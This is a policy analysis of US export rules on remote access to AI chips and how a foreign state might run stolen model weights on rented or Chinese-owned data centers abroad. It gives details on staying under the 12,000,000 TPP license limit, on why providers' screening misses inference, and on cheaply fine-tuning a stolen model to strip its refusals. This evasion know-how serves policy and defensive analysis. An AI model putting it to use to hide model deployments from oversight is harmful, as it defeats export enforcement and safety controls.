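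Nvidia reportedly blocked deliveries of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it and its partners worked out how to comply, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*. Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, reportedly told customers there that they could not ship machines already on order, and that banks put loans for related projects on hold. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* described the suspension as temporary but likely to slow a building boom that Chinese internet companies had driven for two years.

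After the rule took effect, owners of chips meant for Chinese tenants needed other customers. Thousands of B300s went up for sale, many originally bound for data centers serving Chinese companies, and Asian operators began courting American buyers. According to Stan, B300 rents fell by about 7% in a month. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or operators delayed or cancelled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news summary of the firm's work. That is about four times the reported value of Nscale's Chinese leases. The total includes delays, so some of the business may return once operators obtain licenses or find other tenants.

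These effects show that the rule quickly hurt the open trade, but they could both help and hinder a state posing as somebody else. An operator with empty racks and a loan to repay has a strong reason to accept a new customer that does not look Chinese, and to charge it less than a month earlier. Resold servers may also end up with owners that Nvidia never vetted. But sellers who threaten to cut off supply over a single Chinese tenant give operators a reason to check applicants more carefully.

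### Where Chinese computing may go next

Chinese companies' need for foreign chips in the coming years depends on American policy and on China's own factories. Rhodium Group modeled both through 2030. In its lenient scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing and channels Chinese remote access through the biggest American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US cracks down on smuggling, remote access and H200 licenses. The figures are ratios of American to Chinese computing power.

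| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement raises the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12. If everything else stayed the same, that would mean half of the computing power available to Chinese companies comes from rental, smuggling and H200 imports combined. By 2030, Chinese production matters at least as much as enforcement, since strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production leaves the same ratio as lenient enforcement with slow growth. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict and lenient enforcement, partly because fear of Chinese retaliation will keep Washington from committing fully to either.

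The lenient scenario might not be better for a thief. Chinese companies would still rent a great deal of computing power, but from large American companies directly subject to American law instead of from a neocloud in Indonesia. A government with stolen American weights would be unlikely to rent from those companies.

According to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a subscriber-only SemiAnalysis forecast, Chinese developers may shift to training at home and running inference overseas. That would reverse the pattern of 2025, when Alibaba and ByteDance trained models abroad. The shift would make sense because the November 2026 rule targets large blocks of chips, which training needs but inference does not.

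Both parts of the forecast, training at home and inference abroad, face difficulties. Training takes a lot of chips, and under the strict scenario Chinese companies would lose access to both smuggled chips and H200s. Inference abroad needs operators willing to take Chinese customers, and the sellers' refusal applies to small Chinese tenants as well as large ones. That refusal may not last, because operators with idle machines will press for an exception and small leases are hard to monitor. If the forecast is right, data centers across Southeast Asia will routinely run Chinese models for Chinese customers, and a few servers running a stolen model would be much harder to spot.

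## What do US remote-access rules now forbid?

Since 19 November 2026, sellers have needed a US license to supply advanced accelerators to a data center abroad if they know the data center will give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. Smaller rentals remain legal in most countries. The rule is the same whether the customer trains a new model, runs its own or runs a stolen one. It controls the chips rather than the rental contract, consistent with BIS's position on cloud computing since 2009.

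### Why renting a chip did not count as exporting it

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity through a grid or cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. An export means sending something out of a country, and a cloud customer receives only the results of a calculation. BIS likewise did not count it as an export when a company let foreigners use a program on an American server, provided they could not download the program or receive its code, a license key or controlled technology.

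These opinions left Chinese companies free to rent chips abroad that they could not import. The November 2026 rule addresses this with an end-use control, a long-standing tool of export law. BIS can require a license for an item because of what the recipient plans to do with it, even if the same item could go to the same place without a license for another purpose. The rule restricts a new use, supplying large amounts of computing power to companies from the D:5 countries or Macau. Wiley Rein concludes that this considerably narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not overturn it.

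The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the remote-access rule and directed its release, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own export controls, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). An executive order now requires federal rules to use the term "super intelligence" for AI. The rule is an interim final rule, which means it took effect immediately and the public can comment afterward, in this case until 19 January 2027.

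### How section 744.24 works

The new control is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. Suppose an operator in Japan orders 1,000 B200s and has agreed to rent 400 of them to a company from Shanghai. The server maker needs a license before it ships if it has "knowledge" of that plan.

Under export law, a seller knows something if it is aware that it is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness when the seller deliberately avoids finding out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also requires chip exporters, data centers and foreign foundries to investigate who directly or indirectly owns and controls their customers. A seller therefore takes a legal risk if it asks nothing, but is in a much better position if it asks and believes a convincing lie. This difference matters a great deal if the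 customer is an intelligence service, which may be able to lie convincingly.

A license is required when the computing power for customers from D:5 countries or Macau exceeds 12 million TPP, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the Shanghai company's 400 chips total 14.4 million and the sale needs a license. If the company wanted only 300, the total would be 10.8 million and this section would not apply. The operator's remaining chips don't count if it rents them to Japanese customers.

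A customer counts as Chinese under the rule if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company is Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has applied this test to companies that buy chips since November 2023, as it reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The November 2026 rule extends the test to companies that rent them.

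The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, and computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company. If the Japanese operator rented the 400 chips to a reseller in Dubai that passed on access to a customer in Shanghai, the license requirement would still apply, provided that someone in the chain of sale knew about the Shanghai customer.

An operator also can't avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's chips among its own buildings. The rule adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. That description fits a large cloud company's network well, but it fits less well when a customer rents from several unrelated companies, since each operator sees only its own part of the customer's demand and the copies of a model can run without exchanging data.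 Morrison Foerster expects the method for adding up computing power to be one of the main subjects of industry comments.

The control also applies when the chips are inside foreign-made equipment. Many American controls exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but this one does not.

### Chips that are already abroad

The Japanese operator might allot 300 chips to the Shanghai company and add 100 more a year later. No hardware would move, but export law counts a change in an item's use within a foreign country as a transfer, which can require a license. Under the rule, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get a license before the customer's share exceeds the limit, even if that company took no part in the original export.

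Operators already over the limit when the rule came out have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to an operator that plans to buy each new generation of chips, but much less of one to an operator that has bought all the hardware it needs or plans to leave the business.

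BIS will review applications case by case and could approve a lease with conditions. In a January 2026 rule on chip exports to China, it required buyers to screen their own customers for unauthorized remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos a social network plays next, are exempt because BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems alongside their AI models. It is also hard to police, because the same accelerator can rank videos and run a language model on the same day. An operator that relies on the exemption therefore needs a way to know what its tenant is doing.

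### Whose chips count toward the limit?

The rule is unclear about whether the 12,000,000 TPP limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of a site's Chinese customers together. Its background section refers to computing power for "an entity", which suggests a separate limit for each customer, but its summary refers to "companies". Morrison Foerster also refers to "companies", and it advises operators with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve D:5 customers from the rest, which makes more sense if the customers share one limit. A data center with five Chinese tenants, each renting 100 B200s, would be well under the limit if it applies to each customer, but 50% over if it applies to all of them together. Until BIS clarifies the rule, a cautious operator will presumably count them together.

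It is similarly unclear whether the headquarters test covers governments. An intelligence service is an entity in the ordinary sense, but it isn't a company, and people don't usually describe it as having an ultimate parent company. This may matter little in practice, because a state is unlikely to sign a lease in its own name. If it used a state-owned company from Beijing, the headquarters test would apply. If it used a front company elsewhere, the operator would be supplying computing power "for" somebody in China, but it would be hard to prove that anybody knew.

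The control does not appear to cover machines inside the United States. The rule's background section mentions data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and moving a chip from an American warehouse to an American data center is none of these. On 4 December 2026, two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos and colleagues wrote that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. This is a strange gap in export policy, though a thief would have good reason to avoid American machines, since investigators could seize them with an ordinary warrant.

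The rule's summary exempts American companies only from the separate license requirement for five countries. On that reading, an American cloud company would need a license, just as a Malaysian company would, to use newly exported chips in Malaysia to supply a Shanghai customer above the limit.

### What fits beneath 12,000,000 TPP

An H100 performs roughly 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s or 330 B200s.

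The 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier needs 16 B200s per copy, so 20 copies fit under the limit. If engineers rounded the parameters to four bits and used eight B200s per copy, 41 copies would fit. The limit is an imprecise measure of inference capacity because TPP measures only arithmetic, while memory largely determines how many copies a group of chips can hold.

The table compares the limit with the deployments and leases described earlier. It counts each B300 as a B200, which probably understates the B300's score.

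| Deployment | Chips | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One copy for an analyst team | 16 B200s | 5% |
| Twenty copies | 320 B200s | 96% |
| A thousand agents, lower estimate | 24 B300s | 7% |
| A thousand agents, upper estimate | 608 B300s | 1.8 times |
| INF Tech's lease in Indonesia | 2,304 GB200 chips | 7 times |
| National public service | 6,000 to 12,000 B300s | 18 to 36 times |

The rule clearly covers the big commercial leases and a national service, but not a team of analysts. Whether it covers a thousand agents depends on how efficiently the model runs. At the slower rate measured on B300s (1.65 agents per chip), 330 chips could support about 540 agents working around the clock, which would be a large staff for a government searching foreign networks for weaknesses.

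Training is another story. A common yardstick for a frontier training run is 10^26 operations. At 16 bits, chips at the limit can perform:

*12,000,000 × 10^12 ÷ 16 = 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second*

If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed because they wait for data and for each other, they perform 3 × 10^17 operations per second, and the run takes about 330 million seconds, or ten and a half years. Developers increasingly train with 8-bit numbers, which would cut that to a little over five years, but the model would still be obsolete long before it was finished.

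Training requires far more chips than inference, mostly because a developer must complete an enormous number of operations within a few months, while an agent needs only enough chips to hold one copy of the model and answer its next request. The limit still allows smaller training jobs. Adjusting a stolen model, such as by removing its refusals or teaching it a specialty, might take a thousandth of the operations in a frontier training run, which 330 B200s could complete in about four days.

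The rule is inconsistent about whether it is meant to stop training or running models. According to its summary, the restrictions will undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. But its background section refers to computing power sufficient for "training or running" them, and lists dangers such as cyber-espionage and weapons design, which require only a finished model. The 12,000,000 TPP limit is much better suited to stopping training. To stop a foreign state from running even one copy, BIS would have had to set the limit at or below the capacity of a couple of servers, which would have required licenses for thousands of small rentals.

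### The license requirement for five countries

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk of diversion. It has no equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP limit and applies no matter who will rent the chips. If the Japanese operator in the example moved its project to Malaysia and dropped its Chinese customer, its supplier would still need a license. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

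Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. Amazon can therefore expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can. Over time, this should increase the share of the region's computing power held by American companies, which American investigators can question more easily.

The five-country requirement may hinder a thief looking for a small rental more than section 744.24 does. A non-American operator in Malaysia that wants even one new server has to go through an official review, and BIS can ask about its owners and customers. The requirement also covers transfers within the five countries, so it applies when an operator that has lost its Chinese tenants sells its B300s to another local company. But it doesn't remove the chips already there, and a customer who rents idle capacity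 below the limit in an existing data center may not trigger a review.

The rules vary for countries outside the five. Rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule restored older license requirements for three groups of countries, including D:5, according to Morrison Foerster. Elsewhere, including Japan and most of Western Europe, an operator can generally buy accelerators without a license unless section 744.24 or another control based on the user or use applies.

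### What disappeared with the AI Diffusion Rule

The November 2026 rule also formally ended the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had published the framework in January 2025 and announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce it.

The Diffusion Rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) compares it to the rationing that the Allied Powers imposed in the First World War. The biggest American cloud companies and certain allies would have had access to far more computing power than everyone else. Industry and several allied governments protested, and the Trump administration promised to replace the rule with something simpler.

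Some of the Diffusion Rule's conditions dealt with rental. According to JD Supra, one license exception required a certification that covered access through infrastructure as a service. If a shipment exceeded 253,000,000 TPP, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export. That threshold is about 21 times the new limit, or roughly 16,000 H100s. The Diffusion Rule covered many more countries and companies than the November 2026 rule does, but section 744.24 sets a much lower limit for Chinese customers.

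The Diffusion Rule also contained the only American export classification for model weights, number 4E091, which no longer exists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* applied it to the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private. The classification would have made sending these weights abroad legally similar to sending a controlled chip.

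Removing the control probably makes little difference to a thief. A state that has broken into an AI company's network will not apply for an export license. The control might have been useful against other people, such as a middleman who arranged storage for the file or an operator that knew what its customer was loading. Prosecutors could have charged them with an export violation as well as with knowingly receiving stolen trade secrets, which is already a crime.

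BIS can still restrict individual models in other ways, though its authority to do so is less certain. In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through a letter to the company based on controls over military-intelligence users and uses. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, examines the letter in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*. The letter required a license for sending or taking the models out of the United States "in any manner", but it was unclear whether that included letting a foreigner type questions to a model whose weights stayed in the country. The rules on remote use of chips were similarly unclear for 17 years. Anthropic shut off access, so it presumably read the letter broadly.

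### What the Remote Access Security Act would add

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed it by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. The Senate has its own version, S. 3519, and in early December Nanos and colleagues still listed the Act as pending legislation.

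The Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind BIS's powers, but it would not itself forbid any particular rental. BIS would then have to write regulations. It would no longer need to find an export or a transfer of hardware to act. It could control a Chinese customer's access to a machine that had been in Thailand for years, and it could set a lower limit or none at all. It could probably also cover Chinese customers of data centers inside the United States. A Chinese company that logged in to machines it owned there might still not be covered, because the Senate text defines remote access as access through a cloud service.

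The Senate version is clearer about governments than the November 2026 rule. It applies to the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, to entities located or headquartered in those countries, Hong Kong or Macau, and to people under their jurisdiction. An intelligence service would plainly fall within that definition, but the list of countries is shorter than D:5.

The main dispute is over what counts as a cloud service. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes infrastructure as a service from platform as a service and software as a service. With platform as a service, the provider runs the underlying software and the customer supplies its own programs, data or model. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished product, such as a chatbot.

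The Senate text covers only infrastructure. IAPS argues that a Chinese developer could then train the same model on a managed platform, and it recommends adding platforms, including any service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" matters most for a stolen model because it would extend the law to inference on managed platforms. A thief would probably still prefer bare machines, which the Senate text already covers, because using a managed platform requires handing the weights to the provider's software.

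The House text appears to cover software as well, which would let BIS control who may use American AI models over the internet. That would matter for distillation, but it would add almost nothing against a thief who already has the weights. IAPS does not oppose including software, but it wants Congress to set careful limits. It warns that a very broad law could give the executive branch power over ordinary, low-risk software services.

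### Objections and replies

Nvidia warned about losing Asia to foreign competitors. BIS replied that it still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes, and the rule does not restrict most rentals. An operator in Japan can serve as many non-Chinese customers as it likes, and a small Chinese company can rent hundreds of H100s. But sellers have reacted more strongly than the rule requires, so the commercial damage extends beyond the rentals that need a license.

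A better objection is that the rule is unfair to operators. Companies that leased chips to Chinese tenants in 2025 could point to opinions from the Bureau of Industry and Security that cloud computing was not an export. Now they have 90 days to get permission or risk losing their supply of chips. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of these earlier deployments "contestable", and recommends that companies consider raising their concerns with the government directly or through trade associations. The bureau describes the control as a logical extension of existing ones. It sees no reason to let a Chinese company lease 1,000 B200s that it couldn't buy anywhere in the world without a license. That is a sound argument for changing the law, but it doesn't make the earlier leases illegal.

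Supporters of tighter rules also point to the size of the trade. IAPS cites reports that Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase the advanced computing power available to China by about 60% in 2026. That is nearly 900 times the 760-H100 limit in section 744.24. If the estimate is roughly right, most of the trade involves blocks of chips big enough for BIS to regulate, and the limit can greatly reduce it. However, a stolen model could run on a few dozen chips, a negligible share of that total.

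## Can Chinese cloud companies host the model in their own foreign data centers?

Probably, at least on a small scale. Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Huawei Cloud and ByteDance all run computing sites outside China, and one copy of a stolen model would need only a server or two. The Chinese state could simply tell the provider what it wanted, instead of posing as an ordinary customer. The difficulty is the chips. Since 2023 these companies have needed an American license to buy even one advanced accelerator, wherever in the world they plan to install it. (Other states could use these sites only with Beijing's consent, and they might not want to show China a stolen model.)

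### Where the sites are

Cloud companies divide their networks into regions, each serving one area, and divide regions into availability zones, each a separate data center or group of data centers. Alibaba's network is the best documented. In September 2025, it had 91 zones in 29 regions, including those in China (Alibaba Cloud, 2025). The company planned its first data centers in Brazil, France and the Netherlands, and more in Mexico, Japan, South Korea, Malaysia and Dubai. By the time it later announced new zones in France, Japan, Malaysia and Mexico, the total had reached 105 zones in 32 regions. Its largest presence in Southeast Asia is in Malaysia, where it has five data centers, including two that opened in Johor in 2026, according to w.media's *Alibaba Cloud launches two data centers in Johor* (2026).

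ByteDance builds mostly for its own apps. Its most visible foreign project is a campus in Ceará, in northeastern Brazil, with an estimated cost of $39 billion, according to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* (2026). The campus will start at 200 megawatts and grow to nearly a gigawatt. ByteDance is also the main tenant of a campus in Malaysia that another company owns.

Huawei sells cloud services across Latin America and opened a region in Riyadh in 2023. Tencent's foreign regions include Singapore, Jakarta, Frankfurt and São Paulo. Chinese technology companies have signed dozens of agreements in the Gulf since 2018, but *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026) found that much of the work was in surveillance and smart-city projects rather than large-scale AI computing. The largest contract with a published value was a $206 million joint venture.

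Much less is public about the accelerators inside these sites. A cloud region can run entirely on ordinary servers, which are enough for storage, databases and most business software, so a map of regions is a poor guide to where a large model could run. Power capacity is not a much better guide. At two kilowatts per chip, 200 megawatts could supply 100,000 accelerators, but a company that stores and streams video for millions of people will use much of that power for other machines.

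### How the headquarters rule works

The October 2022 chip controls depended mainly on the country a chip was going to, so a Shanghai company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy accelerators that its parent could not. Since 17 November 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) has required a license to supply an advanced chip to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, even if the chip is going elsewhere. A seller therefore needs a license to supply Alibaba with even one B200 for a data center in Paris, but can generally sell a French company 1,000 of them for use there without one.

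BIS's AI Diffusion Rule moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips from the section on restricted users into a worldwide licensing system. When BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters had to decide whether the 2023 requirement still applied to, for example, a sale to a Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia.

The headquarters requirement still applied, according to guidance that the Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 31 May 2026. The bureau reasoned that the requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule, so its promise not to enforce that rule covered only sales to companies without a Chinese or other D:5 parent. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls, but *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that lawyers considered the guidance more a clarification than a new restriction.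 The November 2026 rule has since repeated the requirement, so it clearly applies to new sales.

### Chips bought during the year of doubt

Chinese-owned subsidiaries abroad may have bought hundreds of thousands of advanced accelerators in the year before the guidance, according to a claim relayed in Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole*. The article suggests that these purchases could explain a 366% rise in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. The rise is weak evidence for the claim, because Malaysia was also importing chips for American cloud companies and for local operators that lease to Chinese tenants.

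The claim may be too high. A company with many of its own Nvidia chips abroad should be able to cope with losing rented ones, but *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president said after the November rule that its next model would take longer to train. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba told investors the rule could affect its foreign data center plans. Neither statement settles the matter, since the companies may also be worried about the chips they own.

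Even if the claim is badly exaggerated, Chinese companies could have enough chips to hold many copies of a stolen model. "Hundreds of thousands" means at least 200,000. If they bought only a tenth of that during that year, those 20,000 B200s could hold 1,250 copies of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier.

The guidance lets data centers that received controlled chips without a valid license keep using and servicing them until BIS gives further notice, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*. The permission covers "bona fide" operators whose other activities comply with export law. A provider that ran stolen weights for Chinese intelligence would be unlikely to qualify, but BIS would first have to find out about it.

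The November rule may have narrowed this permission. Section 744.24 seems broad enough to cover a data center that a Chinese company runs for itself. If so, a Chinese-owned site above the limit needs a license by mid-February 2027 to continue operating as before, while a site with 300 B200s does not.

### Owned, leased and Chinese-made chips

News reports often describe a data center as ByteDance's or Alibaba's when the company only rents space or servers there. The building's owner matters for physical access, but the company that receives the chips matters most under American law.

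| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Main American restriction | Where the license requirement starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese provider buys American chips | The provider | Headquarters rule | One chip |
| Chinese provider leases servers from a local operator | The operator | Section 744.24 | Above 12,000,000 TPP, about 330 B200s |
| Chinese-made accelerators | The provider or a local buyer | BIS's claim that American law covers some foreign-made chips | Disputed |

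So a Chinese company can rent 300 B200s from a Japanese operator without a license but cannot buy eight for its own data center nearby. BIS has a reasonable motive for treating the two differently, because an operator in an allied country can refuse or report a customer, and a Chinese owner is much less likely to do so. But this also makes leasing the easier way to get a lot of computing power.

ByteDance arranged to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia that belong to a local operator called Aolani, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. The chips total about 108 times the limit in section 744.24, so the arrangement would now need a license. ByteDance may run the software on those machines, but Aolani owns them, is subject to Malaysian law and depends on American suppliers. A stolen model there would face most of the same risks as on any other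 rented machine. The commercial recommender exemption might help ByteDance keep some of this capacity, but it is part of section 744.24 and does not appear to let the company buy restricted chips for itself.

### Chinese accelerators abroad

Huawei's Ascend chips would let a provider avoid American sellers altogether, though very few have gone abroad. In August 2026, Huawei offered 2,008 of them to the Egyptian government, a deal that would be the first confirmed Ascend export, according to *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026). Huawei proposed 1,408 chips for training and 600 for two inference clusters, all running within 12 months. Together, the 2,008 chips had roughly the computing power of a few hundred top Nvidia chips, which is close to the limit for Chinese customers in section 744.24. The US State Department organized a rival bid, and Egypt soon announced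 a 200-megawatt data center built on Nvidia technology, according to Lee.

Malaysia is considering Huawei hardware for a government AI project worth about $494 million, and Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026) reported that the country was leaning toward it. Malaysia is evaluating the Ascend 910C chip, but *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (Wang, 2026) reported in September that the government had not announced a supplier and that the number of chips was unclear.

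In both cases a foreign government would control the machines, which makes them much less suitable for keeping a Chinese secret than Huawei's own cloud. Huawei is also studying whether to put its newest Ascend chips into its cloud and AI services in Latin America. *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the head of that business gave no timeline and said the chips were still in the early stages of deployment in China.

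The legal dispute over these chips is about how they were made. Under the foreign direct product rule, American export law applies to some goods produced abroad with American technology or tools. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps the worldwide version for advanced chips. BIS warned in May 2025 that anyone using certain Ascend models, including the 910C, might be breaking American law, because Huawei probably had them designed or made with American technology and without a license. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that Malaysia is considering the accelerators covered by this warning.

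The warning could scare off a Malaysian bank or telecommunications company that needs American suppliers. It is a much weaker threat to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. BIS also can't block a shipment by refusing a license if Huawei never requests one, so stopping the shipment would require the buyer's cooperation or a better offer, as in Egypt.

Future Chinese chips should have enough memory to host the model. Alibaba's Zhenwu V900 has 216 gigabytes, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026), and should enter mass production in early 2027. Eight V900s would have 1,728 gigabytes, enough for a 4-bit copy of the assumed model, and 16 would hold an 8-bit copy.

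The main objection to using Chinese chips abroad is that China needs them at home. Tencent is considering moving up to half of its budget for Nvidia hardware and rentals to domestic suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are making similar shifts, according to ChinaTechNews' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). Production can't keep up with demand. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has struggled to expand, and Taiwan's TSMC suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after the November rule tightened the conditions for making their chips. Sending scarce accelerators abroad to run a stolen model would make little sense when the state could run it on the same chips in a guarded building in China. A foreign site makes more sense for chips that are already abroad, particularly American ones that a company would have to smuggle into China.

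### How good a hiding place is it?

A Chinese provider's main advantage is that it will not report its own government. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and a company as vulnerable to pressure from Beijing as Alibaba could hardly refuse. Customer screening is no obstacle when the provider doing the screening is part of the operation. The provider also controls the billing records and logs, and its staff can load the weights. Its foreign data centers already serve Chinese models to paying customers, so one more large model would not look odd from outside.

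The provider has a lot to lose, though. Alibaba's AI cloud and computing business took in about $9 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to Chan. Much of its AI revenue comes from China, but foreign customers would have good reason to leave if they learned that Alibaba was running stolen American weights for an intelligence service. Washington could also put the company on the Entity List. Beijing might decide that one covert deployment was not worth that risk to a national champion, especially if it needed only a few copies and could run them at home.

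Beijing would find it even harder to deny involvement than if a front company had rented the server. If investigators trace a cyberattack to machines that a Chinese cloud company owns and runs, the company can blame a customer, but investigators will immediately suspect Beijing. American intelligence agencies presumably also watch Chinese data centers abroad more closely than they watch a small neocloud in a neutral country.

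The site is also under the authority of another country's police and courts, which can order a search or seize the machines. Local technicians, the landlord and the power company have some contact with the building, even if none of them can see what is running. Malaysia has said that data centers there must follow American chip rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), but it is unclear whether it would act against a large Chinese investor.

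### What Washington can still cut off

The United States can refuse to license new chips and can stop American companies from supplying spare parts, repairs and software updates. This would hurt a company that trains new models much more than a thief running an old one, because software that already runs a finished model will normally keep running it without updates. Without replacements, capacity would shrink gradually as chips failed. If, for illustration, 5% of a site's chips failed each year and nobody could repair them, a site with 1,000 chips would still have about 770 after five years, when the stolen model would be long out of date.

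American officials can't undo a past sale or decide which program a Chinese company runs on machines it already has. They have little power over accelerators that China designs and makes itself, or over the buildings and ordinary servers around them. To restrict these, they depend on host governments or on the provider's fear of losing business.

The fear of a cutoff may fade. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.2 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027, according to ChinaTechNews. That plan gave it a strong reason not to provoke Washington, but a cutoff would matter much less to Tencent if it moved half of that money to Chinese suppliers. The restrictions that keep new American chips out of Chinese companies' data centers abroad are also leaving those companies with less to lose from a cutoff.

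## Why does customer screening catch training runs more easily than inference?

Training a leading model uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and very few customers rent that many. Running a finished model takes a server or two, which thousands of ordinary businesses rent every day. A cloud provider looking for a stolen model would have to pick out one of these small customers, normally without reading the customer's data.

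### What a provider can see

Cloud companies promise not to look at what customers store or run, but they need a lot of other information to bill customers and keep the machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) lists this information, based on interviews with providers and on their privacy policies.

Providers record a customer's name, billing address, card details, IP address and device language. This information is the same for training and inference, and a customer can falsify much of it.

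The number of chips is much harder to fake, because the customer has to order them and the provider has to bill for them. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, running at 40% of their peak speed. One copy of the 2-trillion-parameter model assumed earlier fits on 32 H100s.

Network traffic is nearly as revealing, because the provider runs the network even when it rents out bare machines and can see which servers exchange data and how much. A training run produces heavy traffic between all the customer's servers, in a regular pattern that repeats about once a second. A copy of a model running inference across two servers produces only a busy link between them, which could come from almost any kind of work.

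Length of use does little to help a provider identify inference. A training run lasts weeks or months, but a company might rent an inference server for an afternoon to summarize documents or for three years to run a customer-service chatbot, and a thief's rental could resemble either.

Chips in a training run also draw power at a fairly steady average rate, while demand for inference usually rises in office hours and falls in the evening or overnight. A thousand hacking agents working around the clock would produce a steadier load than a chatbot, but so would an insurer using a model to process a backlog of claims. Providers can sometimes also measure how busy each chip's processor and memory are, but Heim and colleagues note that this is difficult on bare-metal servers, which a thief would probably prefer.

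Finally, the provider meters traffic in and out of the data center. A training customer sends in a huge data set and then exchanges little with the outside world until the weights are finished, while an inference customer loads one large file and then sends and receives text. Even a thousand agents together would send out only about 120 kilobytes a second, less than one high-definition video stream. The large file at the start wouldn't stand out either, because a company that had adapted Kimi K3 to its own needs would upload about 1.5 terabytes.

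Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably recognize both large-scale training and large-scale inference from signals like these. But they found that a provider could not block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Knowing that a customer runs inference is not much help in detecting a stolen model, because the provider needs to know whose model it is.

### Experiments that separate training from inference

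Several research teams have recently tested how well physical signals reveal what a chip is doing. Most wanted to help enforce agreements that limit training, so they built detectors to find training and treated inference as permitted.

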